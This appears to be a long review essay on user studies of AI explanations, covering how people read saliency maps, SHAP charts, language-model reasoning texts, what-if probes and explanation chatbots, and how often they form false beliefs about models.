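Baer and colleagues can't be certain why so many people failed with a correct overlay, but the written answers suggest some reasons. The overlay showed people where to look but not what to look for, and 31 of the 51 named the wrong thing, such as the line's overall trend. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath. Some participants may also have made little effort, although all had passed a comprehension check. Real feature attributions have a similar limitation, since they credit a feature without stating the rule the model applies to it.

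The people with less correct overlays had an explanation that was partly false. Their only clue was the feedback during practice, and they needed some idea of the rule to use it. Many didn't realise how little they had learned: 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those whose overlay was fully correct. Everyone in the study had an overlay, so we don't know whether the less correct ones misled people or just failed to help.

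### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text looks like an explanation anyone could follow. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this text influenced later ones. To find out which ones did, they deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the model had depended on the deleted sentence. They removed randomness from the model's output, so only the deletion could have caused a change.

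Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on simple maths problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the only one of the four that changed the target when deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the altered target would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%.

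Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and accuracy was unrelated to speed. People may have spent more time on the harder questions, which would hide some benefit from taking longer, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that deliberation alone leads people to accurate answers.

Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants scored 37.8% on text from the model DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on text from Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. Some of the wrong sentences must have been more convincing than the right one, even though Levy and colleagues had deliberately avoided tempting options. But each model had only about 25 questions, so a few of them could account for the low score.

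The test also requires people to predict how the text would change if a sentence were removed. In one example, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 meters, and would be right about where the information came from but score nothing. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model starts a different sentence. So the low scores show that people can't predict such changes, which isn't quite the same as misunderstanding why the model reached its answer.

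Later work suggests that much of the information readers need isn't in the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had a model finish its solution many times from just before and just after each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

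Du and colleagues then asked other AI models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. No people took part, but if a specially trained model can't identify the important steps from the text, a careful reader probably can't either.

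*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more positive result on a different test. An observer who sees a model's explanation of its own answer can better predict what the model will do with a related input. Both findings could be true, because an explanation might give a fair idea of how a model will behave without revealing which of its sentences mattered.

A related question is whether reading an explanation helps people notice that an answer is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

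| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers and barely more willing to accept wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, the same as with two-sided arguments. Only the two-sided arguments made people accept fewer wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

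A right answer can come with an unfaithful explanation, so this study doesn't test whether people notice unfaithfulness. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. When people saw one response at a time, they rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones.

### Maps of what an image classifier used

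Researchers had found similar problems with image classifiers several years earlier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) includes an experiment on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The researchers trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a word printed on each photo. A network could learn to recognise the object or to read the word. They tested each network on photos without words to find out which it had learned.

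Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used two kinds of map, and whenever one led people to the right conclusion, the other did not. Since both maps described the same network, at least part of the failure was due to the maps.

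The same paper introduced TCAV, an alternative to saliency maps. The user collects example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how much that concept affects the model's predictions for a given class.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used a task more like a practitioner's job. A spurious cue is an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. The researchers trained some models to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed this by adding the cue to new images, which switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

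Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Model using the cue, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model using the cue, warning |
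|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject a defective model, and only when they knew what to look for. That's fair, but the explanations did help somewhat. Without a warning, people who had attribution maps or TCAV rated the defective model a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made people doubt the defective model, but not enough to reject it.

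The task was hard because a map can highlight a tag only in an image that has one, so users who don't suspect the tag would have to come across a tagged image by luck. TCAV doesn't solve this, because users have to think of a concept before they can test it.

Even a tagged image might not show people whether a model relies on the tag. For the dog pictures, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With SmoothGrad, the attribution method that participants used, the score was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that ignored it. Someone looking at a map from either group would reasonably have concluded that the model used the tag, which would have been wrong for the models that ignored it.

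*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation can reveal unknown cues. It challenges the general conclusion by arguing that some may be effective. If so, users might do better with a different method, although they would still have to notice what it revealed.

### Charts with the feature names rearranged

Both kinds of failure appear in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study of static charts for tabular data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the Adult Income data with charts from SHAP or a generalized additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. Only four of the 11 questioned a spike in predicted income at age 38, which came from one of these problems and was easy to see in the charts.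 The charts were accurate here, but some participants saw the spike and rationalized it.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and gave 97 of them false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. People who saw these charts were as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real ones. They were also as willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to voice suspicions about the tool.

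However, they were significantly less confident that the model itself was reasonable. They seem to have noticed something odd and blamed the model. That is understandable, because a strange chart might accurately describe a strange model. If a loan model did ignore income and rely on something trivial, we would want people to believe the chart that showed it.

A very careful reader might have noticed an inconsistency. The researchers describe altering the overall ranking and the charts for single predictions, but not the curves for individual features, so a feature could rank last even though its curve rose and fell steeply. To see this, people would have had to know what the scores on the charts meant. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart.

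People had some idea of how well they could read the charts, since their confidence in their understanding correlated with their accuracy on questions about what the charts showed (0.49). But people with the false charts read them just as accurately as people with the real ones. Someone can therefore be right to think they have read a chart correctly and still form a false belief about the model.

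Later studies have changed what we know about how well people read explanations more than what we know about whether they notice false ones. In the 2024 practitioner experiment, people again did poorly with these two kinds of chart, but the data scientists in Naqvi and colleagues' study, who took their time, did much better with SHAP charts. Neither study included false charts, so we don't know whether more careful practitioners would notice them.

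### Choosing an explanation when nobody knows the truth

Practitioners may have several explanations of the same prediction and no way of knowing which is accurate. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanations disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

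The researchers then showed 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that predicted criminal risk scores. When the two explanations disagreed, participants said which one they would rely on and why. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. They chose the least popular method only 7% of the time.

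Of the reasons participants gave, 33% were that one method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory behind it or was more recent. Another 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables. Choosing by intuition means choosing the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is accurate. The other two reasons are about a method's reputation, which might be a decent guide but isn't evidence about the particular model.

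We can't score these choices, because nobody knew which explanation was more faithful, or whether the question had a single answer. Krishna and colleagues also report how people handle disagreements between explanations in their everyday work, but only 14 people answered. Seven had personal rules of thumb and five didn't know what to do, which together make up 86% of responses. The other two said they would try to measure faithfulness.

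*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) acknowledges that practitioners have little evidence about which explanation to trust, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare people from having to choose between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. When users see that the methods disagree, they at least have a reason not to take both explanations at face value.

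### Whether the screen could have shown the difference

The studies with a known answer used different tests, so their raw scores aren't comparable. The last column of this table puts them on a rough common scale, where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

| What people saw | Average score | Guessing | Position between guessing and perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct overlay (Baer and colleagues) | 69% | 50% | 38% |
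| 70% correct overlay (Baer and colleagues) | 54% | 50% | 9% |
| Written reasoning (Levy and colleagues) | 29% | 25% | 5% |
| Saliency maps (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*) | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| Static charts in the 2024 practitioner experiment | 43% | 40% | 5% |

This is a low baseline, so an interactive tool has plenty of room to improve on it. But the low scores don't all have the same cause. The people with fully correct overlays had accurate information about where to look and could use practice feedback to work out the rest, and nearly half of them succeeded. Participants in the 2024 practitioner experiment could probably have answered most questions from the charts too. In these cases, people might do better with clearer displays, more practice or more time, none of which requires interaction.

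The people judging saliency maps or written reasoning had much less evidence, so thinking harder about what they were shown could not have helped them much. The maps contradicted each other, and the written reasoning didn't show which sentences the model had depended on. Levy and colleagues' hint showed the result of deleting the right sentence, but readers still had to guess which sentence that was.

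*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods on models that could take a planted shortcut, and found that making explanations more plausible did not reliably make them more faithful to the model. So even a reader who judges plausibility very well can't use it to work out whether an explanation is accurate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for a stricter test of systems that describe a language model's internal activity in words. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may sound right and still be false. The test must be able to prove the description wrong, which means using the description to predict what the model will do after some change, then making the change to see whether the prediction holds.

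Whenever the researchers in these studies hadn't written the rule themselves, they relied on tests like this, deleting sentences, removing captions or adding tags and then running the model again. Their participants could only look at the results of someone else's choices.

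## Does changing the inputs and watching the model respond help?

A what-if probe lets users run these tests themselves. How much they learn depends on which changes they try and what they conclude when the output stays the same.

### How an edit can refute a plausible story

Suppose a model predicts a high income (1) for people who are over 40 and work more than 45 hours a week, and a low income (0) for everyone else. A user sees it predict 1 for a 50-year-old who works 50 hours a week, and thinks it predicts high incomes for everyone over 40. That sounds reasonable, since people tend to earn more as they get older.

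If the story were true, the prediction would stay at 1 however few hours this person worked. The user cuts the hours to 40, and the prediction drops to 0, so the story is false.

If the user had instead changed the age to 45, 55 and 65, the prediction would have stayed at 1 each time, which might feel like three confirmations. But the model's real rule also gives 1 all three times, so these probes can't distinguish it from the false explanation. A probe is useful when rival explanations predict different results. People who try only the changes they expect to confirm their belief may never run such a probe. If they haven't thought of a rival explanation, they have no obvious reason to change the hours.

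### When the output stays the same

Now take a 35-year-old who works 40 hours.

| Change | Age | Hours | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 40 | 0 |
| Age only | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Hours only | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The model uses only age and hours. A user who changes the age, resets it and then changes the hours will see the same output each time, and may conclude that neither input matters. Each result is accurate, but it shows only that the change wasn't enough on its own to alter the output for this person.

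What users conclude also depends on which person they examine. Only hours seem to matter for a 50-year-old who works 40 hours, and only age seems to matter for a 35-year-old who works 50. For a 50-year-old who works 50 hours, lowering either one flips the prediction, so each looks decisive on its own. Four users who each examined one person could reach four different explanations of the same model.

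Static charts do better here. Suppose 40% of the people in the data are over 40, 30% work more than 45 hours, and the two are unrelated. The partial dependence plot for age is then flat at 0 up to age 40 and jumps to 0.3 after it, which shows that age matters. SHAP would start from the average prediction of 0.12 and give the 35-year-old −0.06 for age and −0.06 for hours, which also shows that both inputs count. However, passing 40 raises the prediction by 1 for people who work long hours and by nothing for the rest, and a reader of the partial dependence plot might think it raises everyone's prediction by 0.3.

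Many real models are easier to probe than this one because they output a score that can move a little even when the prediction doesn't flip. In a generalized additive model with no terms for pairs of features, a given change to one input shifts the total by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so users only need to change one input at a time. This method is least reliable on models whose inputs work in combination, which are usually the models people most need help understanding.

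### People tend to change one thing at a time

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) watched 24 people explore mock explanations of a model that identifies birds. One version let them edit the picture. Each of six body parts had two options, such as a red or a blue wing, making 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials with editable pictures, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying another.

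Changing one input at a time is sensible, since changing several at once makes it hard to tell which of them had the effect. But it fails for the 35-year-old. Eleven participants struggled to separate the effects of different edits, and Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers might prevent users from making more than one edit at a time. That would make each result easier to interpret, but users would be unable to discover a rule that only shows when two inputs change together.

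*PRAXA* (2025), a review of what-if analysis in 141 publications, found that current systems are largely limited to single-step interactions, even though users reason in several steps. Users who want to try combinations of input changes have too many to choose from and need guidance about where to start.

Panigrahi and colleagues mostly measured participants' preferences and behavior. Participants rated their understanding of the model about equally for the static and interactive versions, and half of them found the editable pictures overwhelming. Still, six worked out what a confusing static chart meant by editing the pictures, and then read it more accurately. The study included no deliberately wrong explanations. The researchers warn that users might keep editing until an explanation seems to fit what they already believe, but did not test this.

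### Experiments that tested understanding

Few studies directly compare static and interactive explanations. Zhang and colleagues classified the interfaces in 85 articles with user studies, and only one article used both kinds.

The largest recent gains come from *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 43 university students. The students saw a neural network's behaviour as a decision tree, a flowchart of rules such as "if the house is older than this, go left". One group could only read the tree, another could rewrite its rules, and a third could rewrite them with suggestions from an AI. All three then predicted the network's output for 20 cases in each of three tasks. The table gives their accuracy when they could see the tree.

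| Task | Reading only | Editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| House prices | 62% | 90% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 93% | 94% |

These are big differences, but editing the tree also changed the network to match, so the editors were predicting rules that they had written or approved. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Those who could only read the tree had a harder task, because Chen and colleagues had deliberately trained their network on data that differed from the background rules they gave everyone.

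The edited networks were also less accurate. On the data used to train the original networks, those edited without AI help averaged 60% accuracy and those edited with it averaged 70%, compared with 79% for the unedited networks. So people understood the model better partly because they had replaced it with a less accurate one that they already understood, which someone auditing a bank's loan model can't do.

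Another weakness of Chen and colleagues' comparison is that the 14 people in the editing group seem to be the same 14 who took part in an earlier exploratory study, although they report assigning students to groups at random. The experiment also doesn't show whether editing helps people notice a false explanation, because the trees matched the networks' predictions about 97% of the time.

An older study is a better test of probing a fixed model. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm rated applicants to a graduate programme. The algorithm used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to give each applicant one of four ratings from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some people had an interactive interface, where they could change an applicant's attributes and see the new rating, and others had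 a static one. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

The researchers asked 12 questions with known answers and paid a bonus for correct answers. Some questions were about the algorithm's verdict on an applicant, and others were about which change would help an applicant most. In three questions, they hid the attributes' names so that people couldn't use common sense to guess, for example, what raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would do. The researchers measured trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

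| What people had | Correct out of 12 | Minutes | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, no bar chart | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, no bar chart | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive interfaces gave about two more correct answers than those using static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. Those figures appear to count people who had only a list as static users. A direct comparison of the four interfaces gives a gain of about 1.6 correct answers and about 4.3 extra minutes. That gain is still clear, and it is larger than the gain from showing the bar chart.

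Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine deciding who gets in, and understanding the machine better didn't change that.

This is the strongest evidence here that what-if probes help people understand a model. Participants also spent longer with the interactive interfaces, and because they chose how long to spend, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra time. In the 2024 practitioner experiment, by contrast, the What-If Tool group spent no longer than people with static SHAP charts.

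The conditions were also about as favourable to probes as possible. The model was linear, so the same change to an attribute moved the underlying score by the same amount for every applicant. People also seem to have had the interface in front of them while answering. For questions like the one about the unnamed attribute, they could enter the change and read off the result, so those who answered correctly may not have learned anything general. This fits the view that probes help by making explanations easy to check. The lack of general learning matters less than it might seem, since people who use such a tool at work would also have it in front of them.

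The explanations were all accurate, so participants never had to reject a convincing false one. The quiz did have wrong answers, but Cheng and colleagues report only a total score, so we can't tell whether probing helped most on the questions that users couldn't answer by common sense.

### A model with too many inputs to probe

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) found in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that people learned much less from probing. They had 173 online workers study models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can barely do this themselves (about 60% accuracy), so they have few intuitions to confuse with the model's rules. For each review, participants guessed the model's verdict, then edited the text to make the model less confident in that verdict. The model's confidence updated within seconds of each edit.

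Every group could edit the reviews and see how the model responded, including the groups with no explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether editing helps more than reading. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review over 30 reviews, so they saw the model's output for roughly 225 different texts. Yet they guessed its verdicts correctly only 53% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Those scores are poor even allowing for the guesses people made before they had done much editing, and none of the explanations clearly improved them.

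One of the models was linear, like Cheng and colleagues' admissions algorithm, but each word was a separate input. Deleting "my family" from one review helps a user see how those words affect the model's output, but reveals very little about its output for the next review, which may not contain them.

Some explanations helped people choose better edits. The most useful explanation of BERT, a neural network for text, came from a simple linear model trained to imitate it. Participants saw highlighted words in each review, plus a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each verdict. When they later edited new reviews without this help, they changed BERT's verdict on 32% of them, compared with 12% for people who had never had explanations. Their edits also reduced BERT's confidence by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other group.

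So a static list of words made probing more effective by giving people an idea of what to try, even though the imitation matched BERT's predictions only 88% of the time. Highlights from LIME, which explain one review at a time, didn't have this benefit. For the linear model, highlights helped people reduce its confidence by about three extra points. Arora and colleagues report this gain as significant in their text but not in one of their tables. They tested understanding in both exercises, but didn't deliberately include false explanations or ask people to identify one.

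Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, also compared two displays while letting every participant change the inputs. Eighteen people without machine learning expertise tried to reach a target prediction, such as lowering a house price from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few changes as possible. They did this once with SHAP charts and once with a diagram of arrows showing which variables affect which others, both describing the same model.

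In this model, setting one input can stop another from having an effect. For example, the amount of industry in an area affects property tax, which affects the price. Once the user sets the tax, changing the amount of industry no longer affects the price through the tax. The diagram shows this by fading the arrow. With SHAP, participants made an average of 5.7 changes to inputs that had no effect at that point, compared with 3.0 with the diagram.

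Hoque and Mueller take this as a sign of better understanding, and participants also rated their understanding higher with the diagram (6.1 out of 7) than with SHAP (4.3). But total changes, time and trust didn't differ significantly. People using SHAP changed some inputs even after seeing that they had zero importance, partly because they suspected these inputs might matter later or indirectly. Those changes were wasteful here, but a user needs the same suspicion to discover the rule about age and hours. This study also gave people no wrong explanations to reject.

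The benefits of interaction may not extend to general knowledge about AI. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) reports that people who explored simulations learned about topics such as fairness and data, but so did people who read static material, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

### Experiments that tested decisions

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,400 decisions by 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, about whether to accept an AI's identification of a bird. Half of the identifications were wrong. In the static version, people saw similar pictures from the training data, with matching patches marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which parts of the picture the AI should use and see whether its answer changed. They did this about twice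 per picture.

People made the right decision 72.7% of the time with static explanations and 73.6% with interactive ones, which is not a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 60.1% and 59.4%. The next table breaks down the interactive results by what happened to the AI's answer.

| AI's first answer | After the user redirected it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
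| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.4% |

People did worst when the AI repeated the same wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues think the unchanged answer may have made participants more confident in it. If so, this is similar to the mistake with the 35-year-old. In both cases the user reads too much into a lack of change, since an AI can be consistently wrong. But the pictures on which the AI stayed wrong may also have been the hardest ones, so we can't conclude from the table that redirecting the AI misled anyone.

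The experiment measured people's decisions and did not test what they had learned about the AI. The AI's answers were often wrong, but the explanations were accurate because the AI based its answers on the patches shown.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran a much larger test, with 1,296 people in each of three tasks. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they identified someone's profession from a short biography. Static explanations coloured the features that had influenced the AI. With interactive explanations, people could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

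Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate in any of the tasks or less likely to accept wrong predictions. Sessions with them took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for everyone else. People still found the AI's help more useful with interactive explanations in the two tasks about defendants, so a user satisfaction survey alone would have made the interactive version look successful.

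In a pilot study with 15 participants, Liu and colleagues found that some people ignored the interactive features unless prompted, while others played with them at great length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers then added a video of an example and a counter to remind people to use the features, but accuracy still didn't improve in the main experiment.

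Liu and colleagues also suggest that interactive explanations might reinforce people's biases. They asked participants in the two defendant tasks which three features had most influenced their own predictions. People who had used interactive explanations were more likely to choose age in one task, and race and sex in the other. This is a reason for concern about using such tools in court, but it is weak evidence that people misunderstood the AI, because the question was about their own reasoning. Race was also among the three features most closely related to reoffending in the second dataset, so someone who had correctly learned that the AI used race might well have named it.

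As with the birds, some of the AI's predictions were wrong, but the explanations accurately described how it had made them.

### Why the results may not conflict

Cheng and colleagues found a clear benefit from editing inputs, and Liu and colleagues found none, even though both used linear models. But Cheng and colleagues asked people what the algorithm would do, which people can learn by editing inputs, while Liu and colleagues asked what a real defendant had gone on to do. Editing the defendant's age shows how the AI uses age, but not whether the AI is right about this person.

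Baer and colleagues similarly distinguish forward simulation from studies of decisions, in which researchers show people the AI's output and measure how much they rely on it or how accurate they are with its help. They warn that success at forward simulation doesn't necessarily carry over to decisions. Liu's and Nguyen's results therefore shouldn't count as evidence that probes fail to help people understand models.

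Cheng and Arora both tested understanding, so something else must explain why their results differ. The most likely explanation is the number of inputs. A person can try changing all 15 attributes of an applicant in a few minutes, but can't try every word that might appear in a hotel review. Arora's participants also had to guess the verdict before they could edit the text, whereas Cheng's could probably look some answers up.

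In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people who could question a loan model rated their trust in it at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for people who saw only which features were important. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the study had just 15 participants across four groups and didn't measure whether anyone understood the model.

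Cheng and colleagues' result is hardest to compare with the 2024 practitioner experiment, where people given the What-If Tool scored close to chance. Cheng and colleagues' participants had a simple card with 15 attributes, a bonus for being right and several questions that a single edit could settle. The practitioners had a crowded tool, no bonus and a set of answers that included tempting mistakes. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The tempting answers matter most for judging whether the tools work as their designers hope, because none of the other experiments made people choose between an accurate explanation of a model and a plausible but wrong one. Cheng and colleagues showed that probing can teach people how a simple model behaves, but they did not test whether it helps people reject a convincing but wrong explanation.

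## Do conversation, editing and step-by-step checking help?

People can misread an accurate explanation, and a tool that offers them more explanations may not correct the misreading. Xuan and colleagues saw this in the interviews that led to their guiding chatbot. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at a neural network that used six features to score applications for a higher credit limit, and at three explanations of why it gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31.

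The explanations were a SHAP chart of Alex's feature attributions, a counterfactual, and a curve for each feature showing how Alex's score would change if that feature alone took other values.

### Readings that people invent

Participants saw the explanations one at a time and answered the same four questions about each, using only that explanation. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four. The table shows which questions could be answered from each explanation and, for the others, how many of the nine participants inferred an answer anyway.

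| Question | Attributions | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Can answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Can answer | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Can answer |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Can answer | Can answer |

Xuan and colleagues call this confabulation. People didn't know how an explanation worked, so they guessed and reasoned from the guess. One participant said that a feature "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". This is plausible but wrong, because a steep curve shows how much the score would move if the feature changed, whereas an attribution compares the feature's current value with the average.

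In an invented example, each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score, and each extra percentage point of unused credit adds 1. An applicant has an average record of on-time payments, but their share of unused credit is 10 percentage points below average. In a simple additive model, the attribution for unused credit is 1 × (−10) = −10, while the attribution for payments is 2 × 0 = 0, even though the payments curve is twice as steep.

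Another participant noticed three features with negative contributions and concluded that their values were too low and should go up. But a value that is too high can also lower the score, as a large number of recent loans might.

All nine people assumed they could add up the effects of changing several features, and Xuan and colleagues list this among the readings that the curves support. But the assumption can fail, because each curve varies one feature and holds the others fixed. In the earlier income example, both curves would be flat for the 35-year-old, although changing age and hours together flips the prediction.

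Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Many stuck with the explanation they liked best. One had already ranked the features from the curves, found that the attributions seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions, so they kept using the curves.

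Finally, participants questioned an ordinary chatbot, which worked out what they wanted to know and ran a suitable explanation method. They often got the right information but didn't change what they believed about the original explanation. One person read about attributions and still thought the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had answered the person's question without mentioning the mistake behind it.

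These interviews are good evidence that people invent readings, but they don't show how often extra explanations fail to correct those readings. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and Xuan and colleagues don't report how many people changed their minds. Asking a question also suggests that it has an answer, which may have encouraged some of the guessing.

### Telling people what an explanation can't show

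The guiding chatbot, called the Explanation Navigator, relies on the researchers' descriptions of what each explanation is for, how the software makes it, and what people can't conclude from it. A language model compares the user's question with the description of the explanation on screen. For example, a user who looks at the curves and asks which feature matters most will learn that the curves don't measure this and will then see the attributions.

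In the online study, each of the 316 participants saw either attributions or curves, under one of three conditions. Some had only the explanation, with a brief note about what it shows. Others had a restricted chatbot that said what the explanation couldn't show but offered no alternative. The rest had the full chatbot. People with either chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

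Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Only four could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Condition | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
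| Full chatbot | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits raised scores by 21 percentage points for attributions and 18 for curves, but people still missed half of the unanswerable questions about attributions and about two-thirds of those about curves. Offering an explanation that did answer the question added another 16 points for attributions and 26 for curves. Xuan and colleagues think the contrast between the two explanations helped people see what each was for. They cite research on teaching that found people give up a misconception more readily when the correction comes with a replacement.

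The chatbots might simply have taught people to say "cannot tell" to everything. But that would have lowered their scores on the questions the explanation could answer, and for attributions these rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the restricted chatbot and 80.4% with the full one. (The overall scores that the paper prints for attributions, 49.3% with no chatbot and 76.0% with the full one, don't match their parts, which imply 44.3% and 71.6%. The gain is about 27 points either way.)

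It is less clear that conversation caused the improvement. The note in the explanation-only condition described only what the explanation communicates, so no group saw a static page with warnings such as "a steep curve doesn't mean an important feature". The online study also didn't include the ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell how much an alternative explanation would achieve without the warning. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The test used the kinds of question covered in the researchers' descriptions, so some people may have memorised which kinds had no answer.

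The test also measures something narrower than understanding a model. Someone who correctly answers "cannot tell" has avoided a false belief but hasn't learned what the model does.

Participants didn't always appreciate the warnings. Those who saw attributions rated the chart as less detailed if a chatbot had told them only about the chart's limits, although everyone saw the same kind of chart. A designer who relied on these ratings might remove the warning, even though this group understood the chart better than people with no chatbot.

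### Asking an expert or a chatbot

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested conversation under the best conditions by having machine learning experts play the part of an AI system, since a knowledgeable person can answer questions that a chatbot's designers didn't anticipate. The 120 participants, mostly from outside computing, saw heatmaps or highlighted regions showing which parts of a photo had influenced an image classifier. Half then spent about 15 minutes typing questions to the hidden expert, while the others spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation.

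Before and after this, participants compared three neural networks on five photos. The networks gave identical predictions for these photos, so participants had only the explanations to judge which network would do best on new images. The networks' accuracy on a standard test ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%. Guessing would pick the best network 33% of the time.

| Explanation method | Activity | Before | After |
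|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Rereading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
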